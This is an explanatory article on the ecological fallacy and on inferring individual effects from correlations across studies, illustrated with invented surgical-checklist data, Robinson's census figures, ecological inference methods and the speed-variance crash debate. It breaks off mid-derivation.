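# Inferring effects on individuals from correlations across studies of safety interventions

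## Background: correlations across studies and claims about individuals

A correlation across studies is a relationship between averages. Each study contributes one pair of numbers, such as how often surgical teams completed a safety checklist and how often their patients had complications, and an analyst checks whether the two rise and fall together across studies. Researchers in medicine, road safety and injury prevention make these comparisons partly because published averages are easier to get than individual records. But readers usually want to know about individuals, for instance whether completing the checklist would make an operation safer for a particular patient. Statisticians and social scientists have argued since at least the 1930s about whether averages are enough to answer such questions.

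In an invented example, each dot on a plot represents one study of a surgical checklist, a short list of safety steps that the team confirms aloud at set points in an operation. The horizontal axis shows the percentage of operations in which the team completed the checklist, and the vertical axis shows complications per 100 operations. In one study, teams completed the checklist in 40% of operations, and there were 14 complications per 100 operations. In another, the figures were 90% and 6.5. The other dots lie close to the line through these two.

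The completion rate is a *process measure*, a record of what people did on the way to the result. The complication rate is the *outcome*, the harm that the checklist is meant to reduce. The *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the dots fit a straight line. The *slope* is the steepness of that line, here 1.5 fewer complications per 100 operations for every 10-point rise in completion. Since each dot is a study, this is an *across-study slope*. A *within-study slope* comes from comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with patients in the same study whose teams did not. An *individual effect* is the difference between one patient's outcome with the process changed and the same patient's outcome without the change.

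If we extend the line to both edges of the plot, it reaches 20 complications per 100 operations at 0% completion and 5 at 100%. To conclude from this that completing the checklist cuts a patient's risk from 20% to 5%, a reader must assume that the risk for patients with a completed checklist is the same in every study, and that the risk for patients without one is too. The plot can't be used to check this assumption. Readers may make the same inference when the dots are hospitals, countries or, in newer work, AI systems.

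### Three plots that look alike

The checklist plot shows *average process against average outcome*, here checklist use against complications. A study can be included without a comparison group if it counted both, which makes the plot easy to draw. But hospitals differ in staffing, in how much emergency surgery they do and in how diligently they record complications, and any of these differences can change the slope of the line.

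Suppose instead that each study is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which teams adopt the checklist. An analyst can then plot *the intervention's effect against an average characteristic of the participants*, such as the estimated reduction in complications in each trial against the average age of its patients. A *meta-regression* is a regression in which each data point is a study and the dependent variable is the study's estimated effect. The analyst is usually looking for an *effect modifier*, a characteristic on which the size of the effect depends, and hopes to learn who benefits most. Randomisation protects the estimate within each trial from confounding, but patients' average age was not randomised across trials. If the trials with older patients also took place in worse-equipped hospitals, the analyst may attribute to age a difference in effect that was caused by the equipment.

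Researchers can also use the same trials to plot *the intervention's effect on the process against its effect on the outcome*. The horizontal axis shows how much each programme raised checklist completion relative to its control group, and the vertical axis shows how much it changed complications. Researchers who draw this plot often hope to use completion as a *surrogate*, a measure that stands in for the outcome when judging whether an intervention works. Because both axes show differences between the two arms of a trial, a hospital's general level of staffing no longer affects the dot's position as directly as it did when the axes showed raw averages. Other factors can still affect it. For example, the programmes that raised completion most may also have provided the most extra training, and the training could have prevented the complications.

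Twenty trials of one checklist could supply the data for all three plots, and the lines could slope in different directions without contradicting each other. A sentence such as "studies show a strong relationship between checklist use and complications" therefore leaves out the most important fact, which is what was plotted on each axis.

### Three claims that readers draw

The weakest claim only describes *an association among individuals*, namely that patients whose teams completed the checklist had fewer complications than patients whose teams did not. Anyone with the records of individual operations can check it by counting.

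A stronger claim is about *the average effect of changing the process*: if the teams that now skip the checklist completed it, complications among their patients would fall by a certain number per 100. The association can hold even if this claim is false. For example, teams may skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding badly and there is no time, and those patients do worse for reasons unrelated to the checklist. A randomised trial can settle whether the claim is true, because random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything else, apart from chance differences.

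Patients, relatives and lawyers care about *the effect on one named individual*, such as whether a patient would have avoided her wound infection if the team had completed the checklist. Study averages cannot establish this, however good the data, because she had only one operation. The team either completed the checklist or did not, and nobody can observe the outcome she would have had in the other case.

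A large and flawless trial doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose that in one such trial (again invented), 10 patients in 100 have a complication without the checklist and 6 in 100 have one with it. The average effect is 4 fewer complications per 100 patients. Perhaps the checklist prevented a complication in 4 patients and made no difference to the other 96. Or perhaps it prevented all 10 complications but caused one in 6 other patients, say by delaying urgent operations. Both possibilities, and everything between them, would produce the same trial result. The share of patients who benefit could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 10 in 100, and the share harmed anywhere from 0 to 6. Enrolling more patients would make the estimated complication rates more precise but wouldn't narrow these ranges.

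The trial shows that between 40% and 100% of the patients who had a complication without the checklist would have avoided it with the checklist. If surgeons are confident that the checklist never causes a complication, they can take the figure to be 40%. This helps estimate the chance for a patient known only to belong to this group, but it doesn't show which patients make up the 40%. The dots in the original checklist plot provide less information than such a trial because each dot combines patients with and without a completed checklist into a single rate.

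Effects on individuals are easier to study when the outcome can be repeated. A driver can take the same simulated corner twenty times at each of two speeds, and an experimenter can then compare her driving at the two speeds. But the experimenter cannot infer her behaviour from a comparison between drivers. For example, skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, yet a given typist who speeds up will usually make more mistakes. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (2019), written by a clinical psychologist, makes the same point about anxiety and depression. The evidence that they are correlated comes largely from measuring many people once, and more evidence of that kind will not show whether they are correlated within any particular person.

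### Robinson's states and persons

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used census data to give the best-known demonstration that averages can mislead about individuals. Robinson defined an *individual correlation* as one between properties of individual people. An *ecological correlation* is between percentages or averages for groups of people. "Ecological" here refers to areas and the people who live in them. Robinson listed more than a dozen studies of crime, voting, birth rates and schooling that relied on ecological correlations. He wrote that the researchers wanted to learn about individuals but had no individual correlations, so they used ecological ones, usually without mentioning the substitution.

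He then computed both kinds from the 1930 United States census, for residents aged ten and over. Of 13.2 million foreign-born residents, 1.3 million were illiterate, or 9.9%. Of 84.1 million native-born residents, 2.6 million were illiterate, or 3.1%. The individual correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118. Across the states, the correlation between the percentage of residents born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.526. Across the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions, it was −0.619. Immigrants were about three times as likely as natives to be illiterate, but a reader with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were the more literate group. The correlations differed in sign because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.

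The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was positive at every level, but it rose from 0.203 among persons to 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions. This contrast is less damning than it looks, because averaging cancels out differences between individuals. A correlation between averages can therefore be far higher than a correlation between persons even when the slopes are identical, so it is better to compare slopes when the question is how much an outcome would change. Averaging does not explain away the reversal for immigrants in this way, which makes it the stronger half of Robinson's evidence. The figures also illustrate a tendency that he traced back to earlier researchers: merging small areas into bigger ones usually strengthens the correlation. A plot of checklist use by country will probably look more convincing than a plot by hospital, without containing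 any more information about patients.

Robinson explained the problem with a two-by-two table. A state's published percentages determine the row and column totals, but many different sets of numbers inside the table add up to those totals. The same is true of the invented study with 40% completion. It covered, say, 1,000 operations, of which 400 had a completed checklist and 140 led to complications. All three of the following are consistent with those totals.

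| What happened inside the study (invented) | Complications in 400 operations with a completed checklist | Complications in 600 operations without |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower risk with the checklist | 20 (5%) | 120 (20%) |
| Same risk either way | 56 (14%) | 84 (14%) |
| Higher risk with the checklist | 100 (25%) | 40 (6.7%) |

Each row puts the dot in the same place on the plot. If every study resembled the middle row, the line across studies would fall just as steeply, even though the slope within each study would be zero.

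In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian reported that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data for the immigrant example, and that the correlation across states was −0.46, not −0.53 as he had printed. The reversal remains after the correction. Starmans (2018), in *Expeditie Robinson*, a Dutch essay on the history of Robinson's paper, calls the errors small and judges that they do not weaken its warning. He also observes that the division into persons and areas is only one example of layered data, and gives studies within a meta-analysis as another. Robinson's paper about census regions is therefore relevant to reading a plot of checklist studies.

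### The ecological fallacy

Robinson never used the word "fallacy". The sociologist Hanan Selvin introduced the term *ecological fallacy* in 1958, in an article on Émile Durkheim's *Suicide* (1897). Durkheim reported higher suicide rates in mainly Protestant districts than in mainly Catholic ones. These rates don't show that Protestants were more likely to kill themselves, because the extra deaths could have occurred among the Catholic minorities in the Protestant districts. The idea predates both Selvin and Robinson. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who point to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike that already had "fallacy" in its title.

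The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating an association between group averages as if it were the association among individuals. Neumark (2017), in *What can ecological studies tell us about death?*, lists "aggregation bias" and "cross-level bias" as other names for it. It helps to distinguish the fallacy, which is a step in reasoning, from *aggregation bias*, which is the error in an estimate when an analyst uses across-study information to estimate a within-study relationship. An analyst can commit the fallacy and, by luck, still get an estimate with little bias.

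Neumark's example is a public health study of Israeli districts. It found that districts where residents had more years of schooling had lower death rates, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.71, and it recommended raising the level of education across the population. That advice assumes that the people who died were the ones with less schooling, and that more schooling would have kept them alive. Neumark objects that district averages can neither test nor support these assumptions, though he doesn't find them unreasonable. His objection seems the right one to make about most such recommendations. Reversed signs also occur outside the 1930 census. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology papers that compared nations, cites a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across countries, while meta-analyses of individuals find a positive correlation.

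Robinson allowed that the ecological and individual correlations could coincide in theory, but held that an ecological correlation is "almost certainly not equal to its corresponding individual correlation". Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, concludes that individual associations can be estimated from group data only in very rare situations. Statisticians have nonetheless spent decades developing methods for such estimates, because secret ballots and privacy rules often leave them with only totals. These methods need assumptions about what happens inside the groups, because the totals don't contain that information. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) is a recent contribution to this work.

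### How Simpson's paradox differs

Accounts of the ecological fallacy often mention *Simpson's paradox*, and some treat it as a variety of the same mistake. In Simpson's paradox, which Edward Simpson described in 1951, an association that appears in each of several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. In an invented example, teams doing emergency surgery completed the checklist in 800 operations, of which 160 (20%) led to complications, and skipped it in 200, of which 50 (25%) did. In routine surgery they completed it in 200 operations, with 4 complications (2%), and skipped it in 800, with 32 (4%). Operations with a completed checklist have a lower complication rate in both kinds of surgery. Across all 2,000 operations, however, they have a higher rate, 16.4% against 8.2%, because the teams completed the checklist more often in emergency surgery, where complications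 were more common.

In this example, the analyst has a record of every operation, not just averages, and has to decide whether to compare operations within each kind of surgery or all together. The analyst can use causal knowledge to settle that choice. Whether a case was an emergency was fixed before anyone used the checklist, so it makes sense to compare emergency and non-emergency operations separately. Separating operations by blood loss could have hidden part of the checklist's benefit, because a good checklist might itself reduce blood loss.

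An analyst who has only study averages cannot make that choice, because the data on individual operations are missing. In Simpson's paradox, the result for all individuals pooled together conflicts with the results for individuals within each group, whereas in Robinson's reversal the pooled result conflicted with the result for group averages. For a claim based on a plot of studies, the gap that matters most is between the study averages and the individuals within each study. All these gaps arise because groups differ in ways that also affect the outcome, but checking for one does not rule out the others.

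### The opposite error

Inferring how groups behave from data on individuals is also an error, which methodologists call the *atomistic* or *individualistic fallacy*. Robinson's work doesn't show that individual data are always better. In *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, Loney and Nagelkerke (2014) attribute that belief to decades of warnings about the ecological fallacy.

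A vaccine, for example, protects the child who receives it and also protects other children, because a child who doesn't catch the disease can't pass it on. When enough people are immune, outbreaks die out and even the unvaccinated are fairly safe, which epidemiologists call herd immunity. Suppose a vaccine cuts a child's own risk by 90% in two hypothetical towns. In the town with 90% coverage, the disease infects 1% of unvaccinated children and 0.1% of vaccinated ones. In the town with 30% coverage, it infects 40% of unvaccinated children and 4% of vaccinated ones. An analyst with individual records from only the first town would find that vaccination lowers a child's risk by 0.9 percentage points. The analyst might then calculate that letting coverage fall from 90% to 30% would add about half an infection per 100 children, but the actual difference between the towns is 29 infections per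 100.

The individual comparison missed a *contextual effect*, which is an effect of the group's average on a member's outcome beyond the effect of the member's own value. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* makes the general point that causes act on individuals, but the characteristics of a group can be among those causes.

In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed Robinson's data from the 1930 census with a multilevel model, which estimates both differences between persons and differences between states. The states' racial and immigrant make-up did not explain how much illiteracy varied between them. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the associations among individuals shrank considerably. Illiteracy was strongly related to whether a state had Jim Crow laws segregating its schools,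 most strongly among Black residents. So the individual correlation of 0.203, which Robinson treated as the meaningful one, partly reflected state law. Schwartz (1994) had made a similar point in *The fallacy of the ecological fallacy*, arguing that these are ordinary problems of validity that also affect data on individuals.

Health care is also layered, with patients under the care of clinicians who work in teams inside hospitals. Lengnick-Hall, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, therefore ask researchers who study how new practices take hold to check the wording of their reports for both errors. The atomistic error could arise in a hospital where the checklist has become so routine that nurses feel free to speak up even in operations where the team skips the form. Comparing operations within that hospital would then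 show little difference between completed and skipped checklists, and an analyst who relied on that comparison alone would underestimate the benefit of the hospital's policy. A comparison across hospitals would reflect the benefit, but mixed with the effects of staffing, case mix and other differences between hospitals. Part of the trouble, as Neumark remarks of poverty, is that a variable can keep its name but change its meaning between levels. A hospital's 90% completion rate reflects how the hospital is run as well as whether each team completed its checklist.

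## Why the slope across studies differs from the slope within them

Even if a checklist lowers a patient's risk by the same amount in every hospital, a plot of hospitals can slope upward, with the most complications in the hospitals that use the checklist most. Suppose three hospitals each perform 1,000 operations, and completing the checklist lowers a patient's risk by 4 percentage points in all of them. But the risk without it is twice as high at hospital C as at hospital A, perhaps because C takes the sickest patients and therefore also presses its teams hardest to use the checklist.

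| Hospital (invented) | Completion rate | Risk without the checklist | Risk with the checklist | Complications per 100 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 8% | 4% | 7.2 |
| B | 50% | 12% | 8% | 10.0 |
| C | 80% | 16% | 12% | 12.8 |

Hospital A's overall complication rate is 7.2% because a fifth of its patients have a 4% risk and the rest have an 8% risk. Between A and C, completion rises by 60 percentage points and the complication rate rises by 5.6 points. All slopes below are the change in risk, in percentage points, from no completion to full completion. Extending the line through A and C over that range gives an across-hospital slope of +9.3, while the individual effect is −4.

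### The formula

A short model accounts for the gap. Let Y_ij be 1 if patient i in hospital j has a complication and 0 if not. Let X_ij be 1 if the team completed the checklist for that patient and 0 if not, and let M_j be the hospital's completion rate, which is the average of X_ij over its patients. Then:

Y_ij = a + bX_ij + cM_j + u_j + e_ij

Here a is a constant, and b is the effect of a completed checklist on a patient's own risk. The contextual effect, c, is the effect of the hospital's completion rate on the risk of all its patients, including those whose own team skipped the checklist. The term u_j is everything else that makes hospital j riskier or safer than the others. The remainder, e_ij, varies from patient to patient and averages zero in each hospital. We assume for now that e_ij is unrelated to which patients get the checklist.

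To get from patients to hospitals, average both sides over the patients in each hospital. The average of X_ij is M_j, so the individual and contextual terms merge:

average Y in hospital j = a + (b + c)M_j + u_j

The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the two variables, a measure of how far they move together, divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. Applying this to the hospital averages gives:

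across-study slope = b + c + Cov(u, M) / Var(M)

The within-study slope instead uses each patient's figures minus the hospital's average. The subtraction removes everything that patients in the same hospital share, including cM_j and u_j, so only b is left.

In the three hospitals, b is −4. Across them, the risk without the checklist rises by 8 points as completion rises by 60 points, so Cov(u, M)/Var(M) is 8/0.6, or 13.3. With no contextual effect, the slope across hospitals is −4 + 13.3 = 9.3, as in the plot. Epidemiologists call the 13.3 *confounding by group*, because it arises from hospitals with different completion rates also having different risks without the checklist.

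But a contextual effect could produce the same table. If the three hospitals treat equally sick patients, and pressing teams to complete forms takes nurses away from the wards and so harms everyone, then c is 13.3 and the covariance term is zero. Raising completion at hospital A from 20% to 80% would prevent 2.4 complications per 100 operations if the hospitals differ only in how sick their patients are, but would add 5.6 if the pressure does the harm. Even complete patient records from the three hospitals couldn't settle which explanation is right, because cM_j and u_j are each the same for every patient in a hospital. An investigator would have to measure how sick the patients were, or randomize which hospitals change their completion rates.

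### When the two slopes agree

The across-study slope equals b when c + Cov(u, M)/Var(M) is zero, either because both terms are zero or because they happen to cancel. In 1978, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh stated this condition as the rule that the group average of X must be unrelated to the outcome once we hold each individual's own X constant.

An analyst with patient records can check the rule by regressing each patient's outcome on both the patient's own X and the hospital's M. The coefficient on M equals the whole gap between the two slopes, 13.3 in the example. This regression is called the Mundlak model, and *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* describes the coefficient on the group average as the "contextual" effect. That name can mislead a reader who wants to know what the group average causes, because the coefficient is c plus the confounding by group. Anyone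 with the records to run this check can also estimate b directly and doesn't need the across-study slope. For a reader who has only averages, Firebaugh's rule is mainly useful for working out what to argue about.

So far b has been the same in every hospital. If it varies, the slopes can differ even when c is zero and all hospitals have the same risk without the checklist. This is the main finding of *Ecological Bias, Confounding, and Effect Modification* (Morgenstern and Greenland, 1989). In an example from *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007), two groups have the same background risk of 10%. An exposure adds 10 percentage points to the risk in one group and 50 in the other. Half the people in the first group and 40% of those in the second are exposed, so the average risks are 15% and 30%. The line through these two dots has a slope of −150 percentage points, which is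 impossible for a difference between two risks and has the wrong sign for an exposure that harms people in both groups. Something similar would happen to a checklist plot if the checklist worked best in the hospitals that used it least.

According to Morgenstern (1995), in *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology*, the across-group estimate is unbiased if the comparison inside each group is unbiased, background risk is not correlated with average exposure across groups, and the exposure has the same effect in every group and at every level of the other risk factors. These conditions are not necessary, but Morgenstern warns that small departures from them can cause large errors and that nobody can check them from group data alone. Adding group averages of other risk factors to the regression, such as each hospital's average patient age, can reduce the bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

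### Why similar studies give worse slopes

An analyst who has all 3,000 patient records but doesn't account for hospitals would find that complications followed 9.6% of the operations with a completed checklist and 10.4% of those without, a difference of −0.8 percentage points. That estimate is 3.2 points from the true −4, compared with 13.3 points for the estimate from hospital averages.

The second error is about 4.2 times the first. Webster shows that this ratio, which he calls the *magnification factor*, equals the variance of the exposure among all individuals divided by the variance of the group averages, here 0.25/0.06. The error is larger because averaging removes all the variation in checklist use within hospitals, while the same confounding acts on the small variation that remains between them.

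The magnification factor grows quickly as the groups become more alike in how much they use the intervention. Suppose checklist completion in the three hospitals had been 45%, 50% and 55%, with everything else as before. The pooled patient records would then give a slope of −3.5, close to the truth, because checklist use barely differs between the safe and the risky hospitals. But the across-hospital slope would be +76, and the magnification factor 150. Studies with similar levels of use are therefore a worse basis for inferring effects on individuals from the slope across studies, unless their background risks are just as similar.

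When the process is yes-or-no, a reader can calculate the factor from published totals. It tends to be large for such processes, because individuals within a group differ as much as possible. If everyone within each group had the same exposure, the factor would be 1. A small factor means that the plot is not much worse than a pooled comparison of individuals, but the plot may still be bad.

Errors in recording the process also affect the two slopes differently. In another of Webster's examples, the exposure raises risk by 70 points, and the records misclassify 20% of exposed people as unexposed and 20% of unexposed people as exposed. Individual records understate the effect, at 42 points, while the slope across groups overstates it, at 117 points, because the errors shrink the differences between groups in average exposure but not in average risk. Hospitals in which some teams tick the boxes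 without doing the steps could produce an exaggerated slope in this way. However, the exaggeration depends on the errors being equally common in every group, and other kinds of measurement error flatten the slope.

The slope can also shrink when the two averages describe different people, as when a hospital takes its completion rate from an audit of some operations and its complication rate from another sample. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* derives a simple case, in which the slope shrinks in proportion to the share of each group in the sample that supplied X.

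### Why averaging strengthens a correlation

If the risk were instead 12% without the checklist and 8% with it at all three hospitals, complications would fall from 11.2% at hospital A to 10% at B and 8.8% at C. The slope would be −4 both across and within hospitals, so an analyst who used the averages would get the individual effect right.

The correlations nevertheless differ greatly, because averaging cancels out differences between individuals, as it did in Robinson's figures on race and illiteracy. The correlation between a completed checklist and a complication is −0.07 among patients but −1 among the three hospitals, ignoring chance variation in their rates. A correlation is the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of completion and divided by the standard deviation of complications. Averaging cuts the first by about half, from 0.5 to 0.24, but cuts the second from 0.3 to about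 0.01.

So a close fit across groups is no evidence that the slope is right for individuals. Morgenstern fits a line to Durkheim's suicide figures for four groups of Prussian provinces, in which the share of Protestants ran from 30% to 95%. The line accounts for 97% of the variation in suicide rates. Extended to 0% and 100% Protestant, it implies that Protestants killed themselves 7.6 times as often as other people. Durkheim also had suicide rates for the members of each religion, which gave a ratio of about 2.

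### When the comparison inside a hospital is wrong

So far we have treated the within-study slope as the true effect, but b is a causal effect only if teams' use of the checklist is unrelated to the patient's other risks, as we assumed about e_ij. That assumption fails if, as in an earlier example, teams skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding badly.

Suppose that in each of the three hospitals 10% of patients arrive bleeding, with a 30% risk of complications, and teams always skip the checklist for them. Other patients have a 10% risk without the checklist and a 6% risk with it. Overall completion is again 20%, 50% and 80%. Within the hospitals, complication rates are 6.5, 8 and 14 points lower for patients with completed checklists than for those with skipped ones, which exaggerates the checklist's effect. The hospitals' overall complication rates are 11.2%, 10% and 8.8%, so the slope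 across hospitals is −4 points from 0% to 100% completion, which matches the checklist's true effect on the other patients. Bleeding patients don't affect this slope because they are equally common in every hospital.

Webster gives the general result that, when the relationship is linear, confounding within groups does not by itself bias the slope across them. It does bias the pooled comparison of individuals. An appendix to *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* derives this bias as the covariance between the exposure and the other risk factor's contribution to the outcome, divided by the variance of the exposure. Morgenstern points out that a risk factor can confound the comparison within groups but not the one across them, or the reverse.

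Kakampakou, Stokes and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Simulating hierarchical data to assess the utility of ecological versus multilevel analyses* that individual data are essential for learning about effects on individuals. They simulated individuals in clusters, using physical activity and body weight as an illustration, and fixed the effect of one variable on the other in advance. They included one confounder that an analyst could observe and one that an analyst could not, and they linked the size of each cluster to both variables. They then compared the effect they had fixed with estimates from the individual records and from cluster averages. A simulation can only show what follows from the causal structure its designers chose, and the bleeding example has a different structure, in which the averages do better and the −4 is correct. But an analyst with only averages cannot tell which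 structure produced them, and so would have no good reason to believe the −4.

### What the totals fix by themselves

Some conclusions follow from group totals without assumptions about causes or how hospitals differ. For example, if a hospital has 1,000 operations, 80% checklist completion and a 5% complication rate, anywhere from none to all of its 50 complications could have followed the 800 operations with a completed checklist. The complication rate in those operations is therefore between 0 and 6.25%. By the same reasoning, the rate in the 200 operations without a completed checklist is between 0 and 25%.

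Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published this *method of bounds* in 1953. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, give it as a formula. With M as the completion rate and Y as the complication rate, both as fractions, the rate without the checklist lies between these limits:

lower limit = the larger of 0 and (Y − M)/(1 − M)

upper limit = the smaller of 1 and Y/(1 − M)

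Swapping M and 1 − M gives the range for the rate with the checklist. The two rates constrain each other because the complications must add up to 50. If the rate with the checklist is 6.25%, the rate without it has to be 0. A completed checklist could therefore go with a complication rate anywhere from 25 points lower to 6.25 points higher.

Bounds are narrow for a group that includes almost everyone. With 98% completion and the same 5% complication rate, the rate with the checklist must be between 3.1% and 5.1%. But the rate without it could be anything from 0 to 100%, so we still can't tell which rate is higher. Adding hospitals doesn't necessarily help. Hospitals A, B and C had 300 complications in 3,000 operations, half of them with a completed checklist. All 300 could have occurred in either half, so each rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and we can't tell from the totals which is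 higher. Bounds are usually wide for rare harms, because a small number of complications could nearly always have all occurred in either group.

*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) narrows the range by assuming only the direction of certain differences. The paper uses county totals to estimate how Covid-19 vaccination differed between Democrats and Republicans in the United States. It assumes that local conditions reinforce individual differences. If Republicans are less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, then people of either party should also be less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties, where policies and social norms discourage it. About a million health records linked to voter registration supported this assumption. Under the assumption, the vaccination rate was between 61% and 81% for Democrats and between 33%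 and 56% for Republicans. The range for the difference between the parties excluded zero and was about 67% narrower than the range from the method of bounds.

This seems a sensible assumption for vaccination, but it fails in hospitals A, B and C. Within each hospital, risk was lower in operations with a completed checklist, but patients with and without a completed checklist did worse in hospitals where completion was higher. An analyst who assumed reinforcement would conclude that operations with a completed checklist had a complication rate between 2.2 and 9.3 points higher, when it was actually 0.8 points lower.

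### Goodman's regression

Most users of group data want a single figure. In 1953, Leo Goodman described how to get one by extending the line through the group averages to 0% and 100%, a method now called *ecological regression*. In the three hospitals, the line gives a risk of 5.3% without the checklist and 14.7% with it.

Extending the line in this way assumes, as in the first checklist plot, that each of the two risks is the same everywhere. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, show that the method also works when the risks vary between groups, as long as the variation is uncorrelated with the groups' shares, which here are the completion rates. The hospitals badly violate this condition, because both risks rise with completion.

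The violation can't be detected from the totals. If the risks really were 5.3% and 14.7% in all three hospitals, their complication rates would be 7.2%, 10% and 12.8%, exactly as in the table. Both figures also lie inside the bounds for every hospital. The usual check of the residuals (the distances between the dots and the line) doesn't help either because, as Gnaldi and colleagues point out, least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the group shares whether or not the assumption holds.

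David Freedman and colleagues proposed a rival method, the *neighborhood model*, in 1991. It makes the opposite assumption, that people in the same place have the same risk whichever group they belong to, so all differences in risk are between places. Applied to the three hospitals, it estimates a risk of 11.1% with the checklist and 8.9% without, a difference of 2.2 points instead of 9.3. Both methods use the same six numbers, so their results differ only because their assumptions do.

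Jiang and colleagues explain why an analyst can't simply add contextual effects to Goodman's regression. If the risk with the checklist and the risk without it each change linearly with the completion rate, there are four unknowns, a starting level and a slope for each risk. The group averages then follow a curve with only three coefficients, so one unknown stays undetermined however many groups there are. When the two risks change at the same rate, as they do in hospitals A, B and C, the curve is a straight line, and the contextual effect can't be detected from its shape.

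Jiang and colleagues therefore use the method of bounds, which gives a range for the missing number rather than a single estimate. They collected 459 datasets in which the true answer was known, covering 2.4 million geographic units. Their ranges were on average about 45% narrower than the Duncan–Davis ranges and contained the truth more than 97% of the time. These results are good, but they cover only datasets that passed the selection rules, one of which required the new range to overlap the Duncan–Davis range.

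### Palermo

Gnaldi and colleagues had a record of what each individual did, which users of these methods usually lack. On 4 March 2012 the Democratic Party in Palermo held a primary to choose its candidate for mayor. The researchers matched the party's lists with the electoral rolls to learn the age and sex of 564,405 eligible voters in 593 polling stations and whether each had voted. About 5% had. The researchers then added up the records by polling station and used three methods to estimate turnout by age and sex from those totals alone.

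One method was Goodman's regression. Another was a revised version of Philip Brown and Clive Payne's model, which lets each group's turnout vary at random between polling stations. The last was a version of the methods of Gary King, the political scientist who wrote *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997). The table gives the results for six of the twelve groups.

| Group | Actual turnout (%) | Goodman (%) | Brown–Payne, revised (%) | King (%) | Brown–Payne with covariates (%) |
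|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–25 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Men 45–65 | 6.9 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.1 |
| Men 65–75 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 27.8 | 26.4 | 11.0 |
| Women 45–65 | 6.5 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 2.7 |
| Women 65–75 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Women over 75 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 15.2 | 16.1 | 0.0 |

These estimates are very poor. Women over 75 had the lowest turnout of any group, but two of the methods put it at about ten times the true figure. All three methods estimated that almost nobody under 45 had voted. The individual records showed that turnout within the age groups was correlated with the age make-up of the polling station, so the condition for an unbiased estimate did not hold. The similarity between the Brown–Payne and King estimates does not show that either is accurate, because methods that rely on the same false assumption can produce similar errors.

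The researchers then gave the Brown–Payne model the covariates that the individual data had shown to be relevant, such as the share of older voters and the strength of two political parties at each polling station. An ordinary user could not have chosen them this way. The estimates in the last column are still bad. Yet this model predicted the total number of voters at each polling station slightly better than models fitted to the individual records, with a typical error of 15.5 voters against 15.9. It was fitted only to the totals, where its errors about different age groups partly cancelled.

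Gnaldi and colleagues attribute the covariates' failure to the weak link between voting and age or sex, and to the yes-or-no outcome. They also cite a case where ecological methods did better, Baodong Liu's study of voter registration by race in New Orleans, in which most of the methods came closer to the official figures than a survey did. Studies of checklists and complications resemble Palermo more than New Orleans, because the outcome is a rare yes-or-no event and a completed checklist predicts it only weakly.

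## Speed, speed variance and crashes

In the hospital examples, a completed checklist changed a patient's risk by a fixed amount. Driving speed is different, because an extra 10 km/h probably adds more risk for a driver at 100 km/h than for one at 60. When risk rises more steeply at higher speeds, two roads with the same average speed can have different crash rates simply because speeds vary more on one of them. Researchers who compare roads or regions may conclude that the variation itself causes crashes. A long dispute about this began in the United States in the 1980s, when a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour was in force.

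### Lave's comparison of states

The economist Charles Lave asked in *Speeding, coordination, and the 55 m.p.h. limit* (1985) whether road deaths depended on how fast people drove or on how much their speeds differed. The National Academies' *Effects of Speed*, a review chapter, describes his analysis. Lave used data from 1981 and 1982 for 48 states, with each state as a data point, and fitted separate regressions for six types of highway. The outcome was deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, and the predictors were average speed, the dispersion of speeds, traffic citations per driver and access to medical care. He measured dispersion as the 85th percentile speed, which 85% of vehicles do not exceed, minus the average, a gap of roughly one standard deviation.

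States with more dispersed speeds had higher fatality rates on rural interstates and on both rural and urban arterials (main roads). When Lave held dispersion constant, average speed had no statistically significant relationship with the fatality rate on any type of road. He concluded, "Variance kills, not speed," a phrase he repeated in ACCESS Magazine. His explanation was that cars moving at different speeds have to pass one another, and every pass is a chance to collide.

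Lave's predictors accounted for 62% of the variation in fatality rates on rural interstates in 1981 and 52% in 1982, but for a quarter or less on the other road types. Dispersion was significant on arterials in only one of the two years. In *Speed and Crashes*, Shinar describes three published replies that confirmed the link with dispersion but found that average speed mattered too. A non-significant coefficient for average speed, estimated from 48 data points, is weak evidence that speed is harmless.

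### How a curve produces the correlation

Gary Davis, a civil engineer at the University of Minnesota, replied in 2002 with an article called "Is the claim that 'variance kills' an ecological fallacy?" He showed that crash rates and speed variance can correlate positively across roads whether an individual driver's risk rises with speed, falls with speed or is U-shaped.

To see why, let r(v) be the crash risk of a driver travelling at speed v. Suppose that this risk depends on nothing else, and in particular not on how fast anyone else is driving. On a road where speeds have mean m and standard deviation s, we can approximate the risk of a driver near the mean by a Taylor expansion:

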